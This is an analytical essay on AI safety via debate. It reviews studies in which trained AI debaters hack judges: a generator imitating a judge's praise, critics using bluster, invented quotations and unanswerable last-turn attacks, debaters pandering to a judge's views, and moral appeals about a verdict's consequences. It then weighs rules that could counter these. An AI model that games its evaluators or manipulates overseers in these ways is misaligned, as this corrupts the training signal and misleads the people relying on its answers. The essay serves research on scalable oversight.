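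Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and the small model Gemma-3-4B got much worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. The AI models probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could add little and might confuse them.

The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general view as a prior belief. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time with the true view and 13.1% with the false one. After the debate, its accuracy rose to 93.4% with the true view and fell to 8.1% with the false one, which is consistent with confirmation bias. With the false view, GPT-5.2 also got worse, falling from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

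But an instructed belief may not work like a real one. The judge was told to answer from the assigned perspective, and also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false view may have been following the first instruction over the second.

### Do debaters tell judges what they want to hear?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied questions about values. One question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project after learning that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. They put 300 such questions to four AI models several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently.

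The researchers then told each model that it would have to convince a judge, whom they described as someone who would disagree with it, and let it choose which side to defend. For instance, they told a model that had put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their own answer for the one the judge would prefer. When the researchers did not describe the judge, the models rarely switched.

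So the debaters did pander to the judge, at least in choosing a side. Their instructions were to win, and picking the side the judge already favours is a sensible way to do that. But if both debaters are free to choose and both do this, they will give the same answer, and nobody will argue for the other.

The experiment doesn't show whether pandering helps a debater win, because the judge that actually ruled on the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned personality and was told to be objective. Even so, when both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, it chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, no matter which model defended it. Perhaps one answer was usually easier to defend, but Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own views played a large part.

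That complicates the paper's main finding, that debaters win more often when they argue for what they believe. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But AI models with similar training tend to have similar moral views, so a debater arguing for its own view may often be arguing for the judge's too. When a different model compared individual arguments without knowing which ones the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant.

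On factual questions, it seems to matter less whether debaters know the judge's beliefs. Rahman and colleagues also ran their debates with AI judges that were given the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judges' beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. The debaters had assigned sides and scientific sources to quote, which probably left them less to gain from flattery.

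### Would a panel of judges be harder to sway?

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote should cancel some of them out. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p).

For p = 0.61, this gives about 0.66.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of groups of people deciding by majority vote rose from 43.1% before a debate to 62.5% after it. When confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the largest gains in the study. Most of the gain came from reading the debate, since individual judges were right about 61% of the time after it and a simple majority vote added only a point or so. If three such judges made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 66% of the time.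 The groups varied in size, but their lower accuracy suggests that members often made the same mistakes.

Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Adding two AI models to the discussion didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. It fell most in groups where two of the three began with the true view, from 92.6% to 81.9%. When the judges didn't have to agree, a judge who alone held the true view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the false view switched to the true one only 17.7% of the time. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't help.

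Panels of seven that combined different AI models did better, improving from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Judges who were alone in their panel in holding the false view now changed their minds more often than those who were alone in holding the true one. The members of these panels also had different assigned personal backgrounds, so the improvement may come from the mix of models, the mix of backgrounds or both.

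A panel helps only to the extent that its members differ, and an appeal to the verdict's consequences could affect most of them in the same way. People and AI models with different knowledge may still share the belief that saving lives is more important than following the rules of a debate. If a promise to save lives persuades 60% of judges to vote for the wrong answer, then p = 0.4, and by the same formula a panel of three gets the right answer only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single judge.

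### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have tested a debater who makes a moral case for its own victory. The closest evidence on how often debaters do this unprompted comes from Rahman and colleagues, who had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in their transcripts. The models found a strategy labelled "Harm" in only 3% to 5% of debates, compared with 67% for conflicting evidence. But these debaters hadn't been trained to win and had sources to cite, so they had little reason to try other strategies.

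In each of the existing experiments, the judge also answers only one question: who is guilty, which statement is true, which course of action is right, or whether a response is safe. Collman's judge knows that 2 + 2 is 4 but votes for Bob anyway, so they would answer differently if asked which answer is true than if asked who should win. Asking only who should win can't show whether an appeal changed the judge's view of the answer or just their vote, and asking only which answer is true would miss a judge who votes against the answer they believe.

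A proper test would therefore cover both questions. Researchers could take questions with known answers and have the debater with the wrong answer add a passage about the good that voting for it would do. In a comparison group, the debater would add a passage of the same length about something harmless, which would address the main weakness in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. The other debater could reply. The judges would also have to believe that their votes mattered, which mock jurors usually don't.

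Such a test would need only about 530 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the 8.6 points in the detective debates, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift half that size would take about four times as many.

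## Does training debaters to win make the drift worse?

Training reinforces whatever won, whether that was finding an error or telling the judge that lives depended on the verdict, so a debater can learn to manipulate the judge without intending to. Suppose a debater appeals to the verdict's consequences in one debate out of a hundred, and wins 60% of those debates but only 50% of the others. If each round of training makes a tactic more common in proportion to how often it wins, the odds that the debater uses the appeal rise by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 per round. After 25 rounds, it would make the appeal in about half its debates. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real opponent would be learning to reply, but a small advantage can make a rare tactic common if the debater tries it now and then.

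Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small language models on school arithmetic problems without an opponent, using rewards from an AI judge that couldn't see the correct answers. One judge accepted 62% of a model's answers at the start and all of them by the end, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%. With a larger judge, the same model's acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%, and its accuracy stayed at 33%. The larger judge also accepted a neat solution from another model that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. The error was probably an ordinary slip, but the model was still rewarded for it.

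Debate adds an opponent who can earn a reward by pointing out that the total is 41. But the opponent is also being trained to win, and it earns the same reward for talking the judge out of a correct answer.

### Early results with better debaters

Two experiments from 2024 suggested that the opponent does more good than harm. Like the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, both used questions about short stories that the judge hadn't read.

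In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made debaters more persuasive without training them. They mainly had a model write several versions of each argument, then used the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. With the most persuasive models, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. The researchers limited debaters to 150 words per turn because they had noticed that AI judges favoured longer arguments.

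Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a debater for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using the judge's confidence in its side as the reward. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultant mostly repeated its own quotations.

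These results are encouraging, but the debaters had little opportunity to drift. Each had to defend an assigned answer, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so evidence from the story was an obvious way to win. The debaters' replies to each other also seemed to add almost nothing, since the judge was just as accurate when each side spoke only once, without seeing the other's argument. Hearing evidence for both answers was apparently enough. A judge who hears an appeal to the verdict's consequences would need a good reply much more.

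### A critic in training

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, used much more capable models. Its problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both debaters. It wrote a solution as Alice, the generator, then argued against that solution as Bob, the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted on whether Alice's final answer was correct.

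Training never changed the judge, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. Alice began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was supervising a model better than itself. During the debates, the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, and with the answer key as the reward.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
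|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key shows roughly how much Alice could have gained from a perfect judge. Before rounding, the share of that gain that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45,

or 45%. This figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers trained with the answer key only once. If that run had peaked one point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37%.

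When Alice trained without a critic, her accuracy fell after its peak even as the judge's approval kept rising, but with a critic it levelled off. This matters more than the two-point gain because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

Training Bob also seems to have been necessary. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than the version without a critic.

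### Tricks that work on any question

Without Bob, Alice learned to add commentary to her solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained it. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. Alice answered 128 and added remarks in which an imaginary Bob found no flaws and an imaginary judge praised the logic. The real judge agreed, but the correct answer is 704, because the last letter could arrive at various points in the afternoon, or the secretary could already have typed it.

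Alice could attach the same commentary to a problem in geometry or algebra. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems. Alice's mathematical skill then carried over much less well to new problems, but her ability to persuade the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while the mathematics varies.

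If that is right, appeals to the verdict's consequences should be easy to learn. "Your ruling will shape future systems" fits a debate on almost any question, so a debater who finds that it works on a particular judge can reuse it with that judge in chemistry, history or law.

### The word limit

Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in the early runs, when long objections from Bob, the critic, were winning almost every debate. They then limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and took away part of his reward if he wrote more. Training became stable, with similar results at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob still used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, but Alice's accuracy held up.

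Instructions had much less effect. Long objections swayed the judge despite its instruction to ignore persuasive language. Most runs also instructed Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he was picking at ambiguities such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A Bob instructed to make the strongest case against Alice ended up behaving the same way.

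The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she soon learned during training to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers won more often. So telling debaters to avoid moral appeals would probably achieve little while the judge keeps rewarding those appeals.

The 150-word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error. But Kenton and colleagues think debaters will hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

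A word limit is effective against tactics that need a lot of words. But an appeal to the verdict's consequences can be as short as "Rejecting this answer will teach future systems to be careful, and that will save lives," which would fit easily within Bob's strictest limit. A tight limit might even encourage such appeals, because a proper objection to a long proof takes more words.

### Why another critic did worse

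At about the same time, another team trained smaller models to debate mathematics problems, and its critic learned to win with spurious objections. It called solutions incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language, whether or not they were correct. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, when nobody could reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the share of solutions that were correct kept rising.

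A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that, on the merits, the judge would accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but the critic's bluster makes it reject a fraction s of all solutions regardless. The advantage of being correct is then

0.9 × (1 − s) − 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.6 × (1 − s).

With no bluster, a correct solution is 60 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one. If bluster works half the time, the advantage is 30 points, which is still enough to train the generator to be right. If it works 95% of the time, the advantage is only 3 points, and the randomness in the judge's votes can easily hide it. That may be why accuracy can rise for a while under a bad critic but collapse under one that nearly always wins.

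Bluster of this kind weakens the training signal without reversing it, because it works equally well against right and wrong answers. An appeal to the verdict's consequences can reverse the signal, because it usually favours one particular answer. Suppose the farmers' compound is harmless, and the judge would accept "safe" 90% of the time on the merits and "toxic" 30% of the time. Suppose also that whichever debater wants a verdict of "toxic" argues that it would make future systems careful, and that this appeal succeeds in half of all debates, with the judge deciding the rest on the merits. If Alice says "safe", she wins 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. If she says "toxic", she wins 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% of the time, so training will teach her to say "toxic". In this example, the wrong answer wins more often than the right one if the appeal succeeds in more than three-eighths of debates.

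Kenton and colleagues suggest that their critic did less damage than the other team's because their model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. The other team's model could already solve most of its easier problems and judge the solutions well. Kenton and colleagues think this led the other team to weaken the model by restricting its reasoning.

This makes sense as part of the explanation, because a critic who reads mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and can win only by misleading the judge. It can't be all of it, because about three-quarters of Alice's answers were correct at her peak, so their Bob was usually in the same position. The other team blamed the rules of its debate, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and let the critic speak last. The main debates at Google DeepMind had both of these rules too.

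The judge's ability and the limits on Bob probably mattered too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, Bob began inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to the level she had reached with the stronger judge, although she also started using capital letters and making accusations.

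### When the judge checks the critic

Elasky and colleagues studied what a judge needs to benefit from a critic. They did no training, and let the critic agree with any answer it assessed as right. They tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge's score gave equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. In three pairs, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

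The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems and concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026) that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

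A judge can check a critic's objection to a program by working through the input that supposedly breaks the program, but it has no similar way to check a claim that its verdict will make future systems kinder. At best, it can recognise that the claim is irrelevant.

Even in mathematics, debaters find it hard to win by persuading the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the debater Bob. He learned well when they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. A debater in that position would have good reason to use a moral appeal instead if the judge responded to it more readily.

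### What carries over from mathematics?

None of these experiments shows that training produces appeals to values or consequences. Mathematics leaves little room for them, since the judge rules on a final answer and can try to work it out itself. Kenton and colleagues warn that tasks involving value judgements may behave differently, because without an objective answer the judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a plausible story. The format may also matter. When they had the judge choose the better of two solutions with no critic, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. Collman's judge also compares two sides, choosing between Alice and Bob.

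The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning also rewards manipulation. The speaker answered that the other debater has to expose manipulation, and that judges can reject arguments from anyone who isn't clearly debating in good faith. This should work against invented quotations, but it is less clear that it would work against a sincere and accurate claim that a verdict would do good.

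Researchers would also find it harder to notice the problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that, where there is no answer key, a more powerful AI judge that plays no part in training could take its place. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against AI judges that reason before scoring learned to produce adversarial outputs, meaning text that exploits how AI judges score. These outputs got high marks even from the stronger judge that served as the study's gold standard. They also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that uses an AI judge.

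In the mathematics experiment, the answer key showed that accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose. But if debaters arguing about whether farmers should spray near schools learned to appeal to the judge's concern for children, developers might see only the rising approval and conclude that training was going well.

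## Which rules could keep AI debaters on the question, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy is to ban debaters from asking for the judge's vote because of the vote's effects or because the judge is morally obliged to give it. They could still argue about consequences when the question is about consequences.

### The case for a ban and the case against

A ban on off-question arguments gives debaters less room to manipulate the judge, because they can no longer look for a subject on which the judge is easy to fool. It also keeps verdicts interpretable. If judges may vote that a compound is toxic in order to encourage careful systems, later readers can't tell whether the judge thought it was toxic.

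The best argument for banning debaters from ignoring the question is probably that a ban makes violations visible. Joe Collman calls this the core issue in the comments under *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. If well-behaved systems sometimes ignore the question for good reasons, ignoring it is only weak evidence that a system is misbehaving.

Rewarding good exceptions could make an ignored question much weaker evidence that a system is manipulative. As an invented example, suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is manipulative, and that a manipulative system would ignore the question in 20% of debates. If a well-behaved system would ignore it in only 1%, then seeing the system ignore the question once should raise the developers' estimate from 10% to 69%. If judges have been rewarding good exceptions, and a well-behaved system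 ignores the question in 15% of debates, the estimate should rise only to 13%.

The first argument against a ban is the burning building example, in which one debater warns of a fire and the other says that lunch should be at one o'clock. A strict ban would reward the debater who talked about lunch. A careless ban would also punish debaters for correcting a bad question, and Collman points out that explaining what is wrong with the question is sometimes the only safe answer. A careful ban can allow corrections, since they change the right answer, but debaters will then present their plans as corrections, and someone will have to tell the two apart.

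Collman doubts that oversight can solve the problem, because the overseer can also be persuaded, and the exceptions that win will be the ones that persuade both the overseer and the judge. This is true, but there should be fewer of them, especially if the overseer has a narrower job than the judge. On most questions, a ban seems worth having if people can enforce it and there is another channel for urgent warnings. Whether it works depends mostly on enforcement, because competitive debaters turned their bans into one more thing to argue about.

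The 2 + 2 debate, in which Alice says 4 and Bob offers a plan to prevent human extinction, is a good test of each method.

### Rules about what debaters may say

Developers can tell the judge to ignore anything a debater says about the effects of the verdict. This has almost no downside, and it should help with judges who haven't considered whether such arguments count. But Collman's judge has already been told to pick the best answer and is deciding whether to obey, so Bob can argue against a second instruction just as he argued against the first.

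One might expect AI judges to follow instructions more reliably. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 of them wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked for scores from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive sentences to the solutions without changing the mathematics. One type of sentence appealed crudely to the judge's values by telling it that, as a model designed to value logic and accuracy, it was naturally aligned with the solution's reasoning.

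The main results cover 24 combinations of four judges and six collections of problems. The appeal to the judge's values raised the average score in 20 of them, by an average of 2.3% in those 20. Telling the judge that it had previously approved similar reasoning raised the score in 22, by an average of 3.6%. Appeals to pity raised it in only seven, perhaps because the example sentence admits that the solution may have limitations.

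These effects are small. On a typical score of 3.5, a rise of 2.3% is less than a tenth of a point, and the averages leave out the combinations in which scores didn't rise. There was also no opponent to object. Still, a sentence about the judge's character shouldn't affect the mark for a wrong solution at all. The instructions Hwang and colleagues added to counter the persuasion only partly reduced its effect.

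An instruction may work better if it gives the judge a task. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* notes that generic warnings have not been enough to help people tell persuasive presentation from sound reasoning. It suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they rule. Developers could add a line to this assessment where the judge writes down each debater's answer. In the 2 + 2 debate, the judge would have to leave Bob's line blank. The judge could still vote for Bob, but would know that he had not given an answer, and the assessment would record it.

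**Penalising the appeal.** Developers can also take reward away from a debater who makes a forbidden appeal. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Bob wins half his debates if he answers the question and 80% if he ignores it. If an enforcer catches him a fraction d of the time and deducts F, ignoring the question stops paying when

d × F > 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

If the enforcer catches 60% of violations, the penalty has to exceed half the value of a win. But training rewards the appeals that the enforcer misses, so Bob will learn to disguise them. If the enforcer then catches only 10%, the penalty has to exceed three times the value of a win.

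Penalties that large are dangerous when the enforcer makes mistakes. If the enforcer wrongly punishes 5% of proper arguments about consequences, a penalty of 3 makes honest debaters lose an average of 0.15 per such argument. They would learn to avoid discussing consequences even when these are relevant, as in a debate over whether to ban a pesticide. And if Alice receives whatever Bob loses, to keep the game zero-sum, she has an incentive to accuse him whether or not he broke the rule.

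The judge shouldn't decide the penalty, because a judge whom Bob has persuaded to reward the plan won't punish him for proposing it. Software can enforce a word limit without anybody's judgement, but enforcing relevance still requires something like another judge.

**Removing the appeal.** A mediator could read the debate before the judge does and delete the appeal. In the 2 + 2 debate, this would leave Bob with no argument, and the judge would vote for Alice. This is the strongest of the rules on speech because the judge never sees the appeal and so doesn't have to disregard it. The same is true of evidence that US courts exclude under Rule 403.

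Bob now has to persuade the mediator to leave the plan in. Suppose his appeal would sway 60% of judges and get past 20% of mediators. If those chances are independent, it succeeds 12% of the time. But an argument that persuades a mediator will probably persuade a judge too, so the true success rate could be close to 20%. Developers can make mediators harder to sway by having them read one passage at a time and answer only whether it bears on the sum, so that they never have to decide whether Bob deserves a reward.

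Some appeals will get through because they don't look like appeals. A debater who mentions that the compound was found in a school's drinking water may be giving evidence about exposure, but the judge will also think about the children. The mediator may also delete something the judge needed without the judge knowing. Developers should therefore keep the deleted passages and have someone else review a sample.

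### Rules about the format

**Fixed answers and assigned sides.** If the only permitted answers are 4 and 5, Bob can't submit a plan. Collman thinks this removes the problem in practice, though in theory a judge could still choose the wrong answer because doing so would do some good. Assigning sides also stops debaters from choosing the answer the judge already prefers, which models often did when Carro and colleagues tested them.

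Assigning sides restricts which answer a debater defends, but not which arguments it uses. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters with assigned sides still had instructions to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and to treat winning as the primary objective. A debater who has to defend a wrong answer to an arithmetic question has no good argument about the arithmetic, so its best option may be to appeal to the verdict's consequences. Assigning sides therefore gives half the debaters an extra reason to stray from the question.

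Elasky and colleagues avoided this by having one debater propose an answer and letting the critic choose whether to support or oppose it. The judge rules only on the proposed answer. If Alice proposes 4, Bob can agree. If Bob proposes his plan, the judge only has to decide whether it correctly answers the question, without comparing its value with anything else. In training, though, developers would need to reward the critic for agreeing when agreement is right, because a critic that gets no reward for agreeing will soon stop doing so.

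The main drawback of fixed answers is that somebody has to know the possible answers in advance. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one answer from about a million, but only if developers can list the million. Sometimes every listed answer is unsafe because the question is mistaken. Collman also worries that people would abandon a system this slow for a more convenient one and lose the protection it offers.

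**Judging one small step.** Barnes and colleagues developed their 2020 protocol because free-form debates kept failing, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on each. They had set themselves the target of judges finding the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Instead, a dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the debate away from the weak part of an argument. Under the new rules, a debate works like this:

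1. Each debater makes an argument of two to four claims, with a limit of 250 characters for the whole argument.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round.
5. When nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

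A debater can also cross-examine a copy of the opponent from an earlier round, which doesn't know what has happened since. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each count is defensible alone, but together they count 5 twice. In cross-examination, the earlier copy has to define "between" before it knows which count is under attack. If it says "more than 5 and at most 10" for the upper range, then 7 is the only prime in that range.

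Cross-examination should work well on Bob. Alice can ask a copy of him from earlier in the debate what 2 + 2 is. If it says 4, she can quote its agreement, and if it talks about extinction instead, she can show the judge that it won't answer. This is easy with AI systems because developers can copy them, whereas human debaters have to imitate copying by working in pairs or replaying parts of the debate.

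But the rules leave Bob a way to win. Suppose Alice objects that his plan doesn't answer the question and that it wouldn't work. Bob concedes the first objection and challenges the second. The next round is about whether the plan would work, and if Bob wins that round he wins the debate, even though he has admitted that his plan doesn't answer the question. In the 2019 experiments, the dishonest debater could even choose which challenged objection to pursue. Alice can protect herself by objecting only that the plan is irrelevant. A better rule would make an answer lose automatically once its author concedes that it doesn't address the question.

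The judge's standard, "more accurate and helpful", is another weakness, because Bob can argue that a reminder about arithmetic doesn't make a plan to save the world more helpful. Developers could drop the word "helpful" for factual questions.

Collman expects this kind of format to be less affected than others. In the last round, the judge may see the conclusion that they should break the rules without seeing the argument for it, and will then probably follow the instructions. Collman still hesitates to claim that a superintelligence couldn't persuade a well-trained judge within 1,000 characters. The judge can also see the earlier rounds, which Barnes and colleagues included because the last claim often makes no sense without them. Collman says developers would have to throw out the transcript and arrange for "judge amnesia", since Bob can repeat his appeal at every step. Giving the last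 step to a new judge would have much the same effect.

More recent theory suggests that a judge may need to see very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the fewest bits of a transcript that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. If that number is small, most of what Bob says needn't reach the judge. But this result is about computational problems, where the part the judge inspects settles the matter. A debate about whether farmers should spray near schools may have no such part, and even factual arguments can contain flaws that neither debater can locate.

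**Discarding the answer.** Collman also considers using human verdicts to train the debaters but discarding the answers from those debates. People would see answers only from debates decided by an AI judge trained to predict human verdicts. Bob then can't argue that his plan should win so that people can use it.

The debater who offers a plan instead of answering the question can still argue that a vote for him will encourage useful answers in later debates, and Collman concludes that he still wins. The rule removes only his other argument, which is weaker because people can use the plan even if it loses an ordinary debate. If people vote for answers that ignore the question, the AI judge will also learn to predict those votes. Under the rule, developers also get no answers from the debates that people judge most carefully.

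### Checking facts doesn't check relevance

Step-by-step judging works mainly by exposing false claims. Developers could expose them more directly by giving the judge a fact-checker, but this doesn't help against a debater whose claims are true, and it may make things worse.

*Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a proposal for follow-up research, describes an experiment in which AI models debated questions about three invented worlds. The debaters could read a page-long description of the relevant world. The judge couldn't, but could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement. One judge was the same model as the debaters, with 70 billion parameters, and the other was a smaller model with 8 billion. The dishonest debater won this share of debates:

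| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

A few checks made both judges worse. The larger judge's error rate rose from 1.9% to 9.4% over 318 debates, which is too big a rise to be chance. The evidence for the smaller judge is weaker, partly because the experiment used only 106 questions, with three debates on each. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with no checks would probably have made at most one or two mistakes in them.

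One of the two main causes of the larger judge's new mistakes was that the fact-checker sometimes rejected true statements by the honest debater. For example, it answered "no" when the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute", because the text didn't mention disputes. This fault in the experiment's design explains about 60% of the new mistakes. The follow-up proposal acknowledges that the design could have produced the whole effect.

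The other cause, which matters more here, is that the judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that this debater had the better argument. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this kind. Stronger judges seem less likely to make this mistake, but people often trust a speaker more after one of the speaker's claims proves true.

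If the judge in the 2 + 2 debate checks Bob's figures on pandemics and they are all correct, Bob looks more reliable and the plan looks more valuable, but the judge has no more reason to think the plan answers the question. To help with that, a fact-checker would also have to report whether each statement bears on the answer. It would then be doing the mediator's job, with the same weaknesses.

### Rules about who judges

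Developers could look for a judge who strictly follows instructions, whatever the consequences. Collman calls this judge, who votes for 4, "Kant 2.0", after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought some duties hold regardless of their consequences.

AI models may stick to the legally relevant facts more closely than experienced human judges do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The experiment varied whether the defendant was remorseful and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. Only the ruling was legally relevant. The federal judges were more likely to uphold the conviction if the defendant was unremorseful, and the earlier ruling had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling regardless of remorse. When that ruling supported convicting a remorseful defendant,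 GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the human judges did.

Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, but remorse still made no difference. When they asked it to assess the decision as a legal scholar instead of a judge, its answers began to depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. A debater might get the same result by persuading an AI judge to adopt a different role.

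The results for newer models are mixed. Sympathy affected the models' decisions in four of the eight tests in which they read the full case, once in the opposite direction to its effect on human judges. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it read summaries of the longest documents, but they also report that those details were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it read in full. Models may differ in how they respond to sympathy, in which case developers have to test each one. The experiment used only one case, in which no lawyer argued that the judge should set the law aside.

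Posner and Saran don't think GPT-4o was the better judge. It ruled much as law students had, and Posner and Saran value the human ability to depart from a rule that leads to a bad result. Their concern is reasonable in court, but it matters less when the judge only has to say which answer is correct, because developers can decide separately how to act on that answer.

Collman has related doubts about Kant 2.0. A good enough argument might convert such a judge to caring about consequences. Someone who would still vote for one o'clock while the building burned may also have values that shouldn't shape a powerful system. Such a judge might also reward a correct answer that is dangerous to publish. Collman suggests a second person who does care about consequences could decide whether to release the answer. This division makes sense as long as the second decision doesn't change the debaters' rewards.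 Collman thinks choosing better human judges could greatly delay the problem but not solve it.

Developers could add a third speaker whose only job is to argue that the judge should follow the instructions. Collman raises two objections. First, somebody has to train this advocate, and that probably takes a human judge who can already resist appeals to values and consequences. Second, if a persuasive argument for following the rules exists, Alice has every reason to make it herself, and if she can't find one, the advocate probably can't either.

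The advocate might still help sometimes. Suppose it talks the judge out of 30% of the votes that Bob's appeal would have won. If the appeal would otherwise win 80% of debates, it now wins 56%, and training still pushes debaters to ignore the question. If it would otherwise win 65%, it now wins 45.5%, and answering becomes the better strategy. An advocate is most useful when the appeal would otherwise win only a modest majority of debates. When word limits are tight, it also saves Alice from using her space on the rules.

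Collman thinks very capable debaters require a non-human judge. That judge would have to use debate to serve human values within fixed limits, without applying those values anew in each verdict. Collman had no method for building such a judge, and one that only imitates human verdicts would copy the votes for Bob.

Gupta and colleagues, who found that AI judges' safety ratings changed when a prompt mentioned consequences, propose two remedies. The first is blind evaluation, which means not telling the judge what its verdict will lead to. The second is extra training to make the judge indifferent to the stakes. Blind evaluation is sensible and easy to set up, but in a debate Bob can tell the judge about the consequences himself, so a mediator is needed as well. Extra training looks more promising. Developers could add appeals like Bob's to thousands of debates with known answers and reward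 the judge for ruling correctly anyway. However, the judge may learn to recognise only those particular appeals and still be swayed by new ones.

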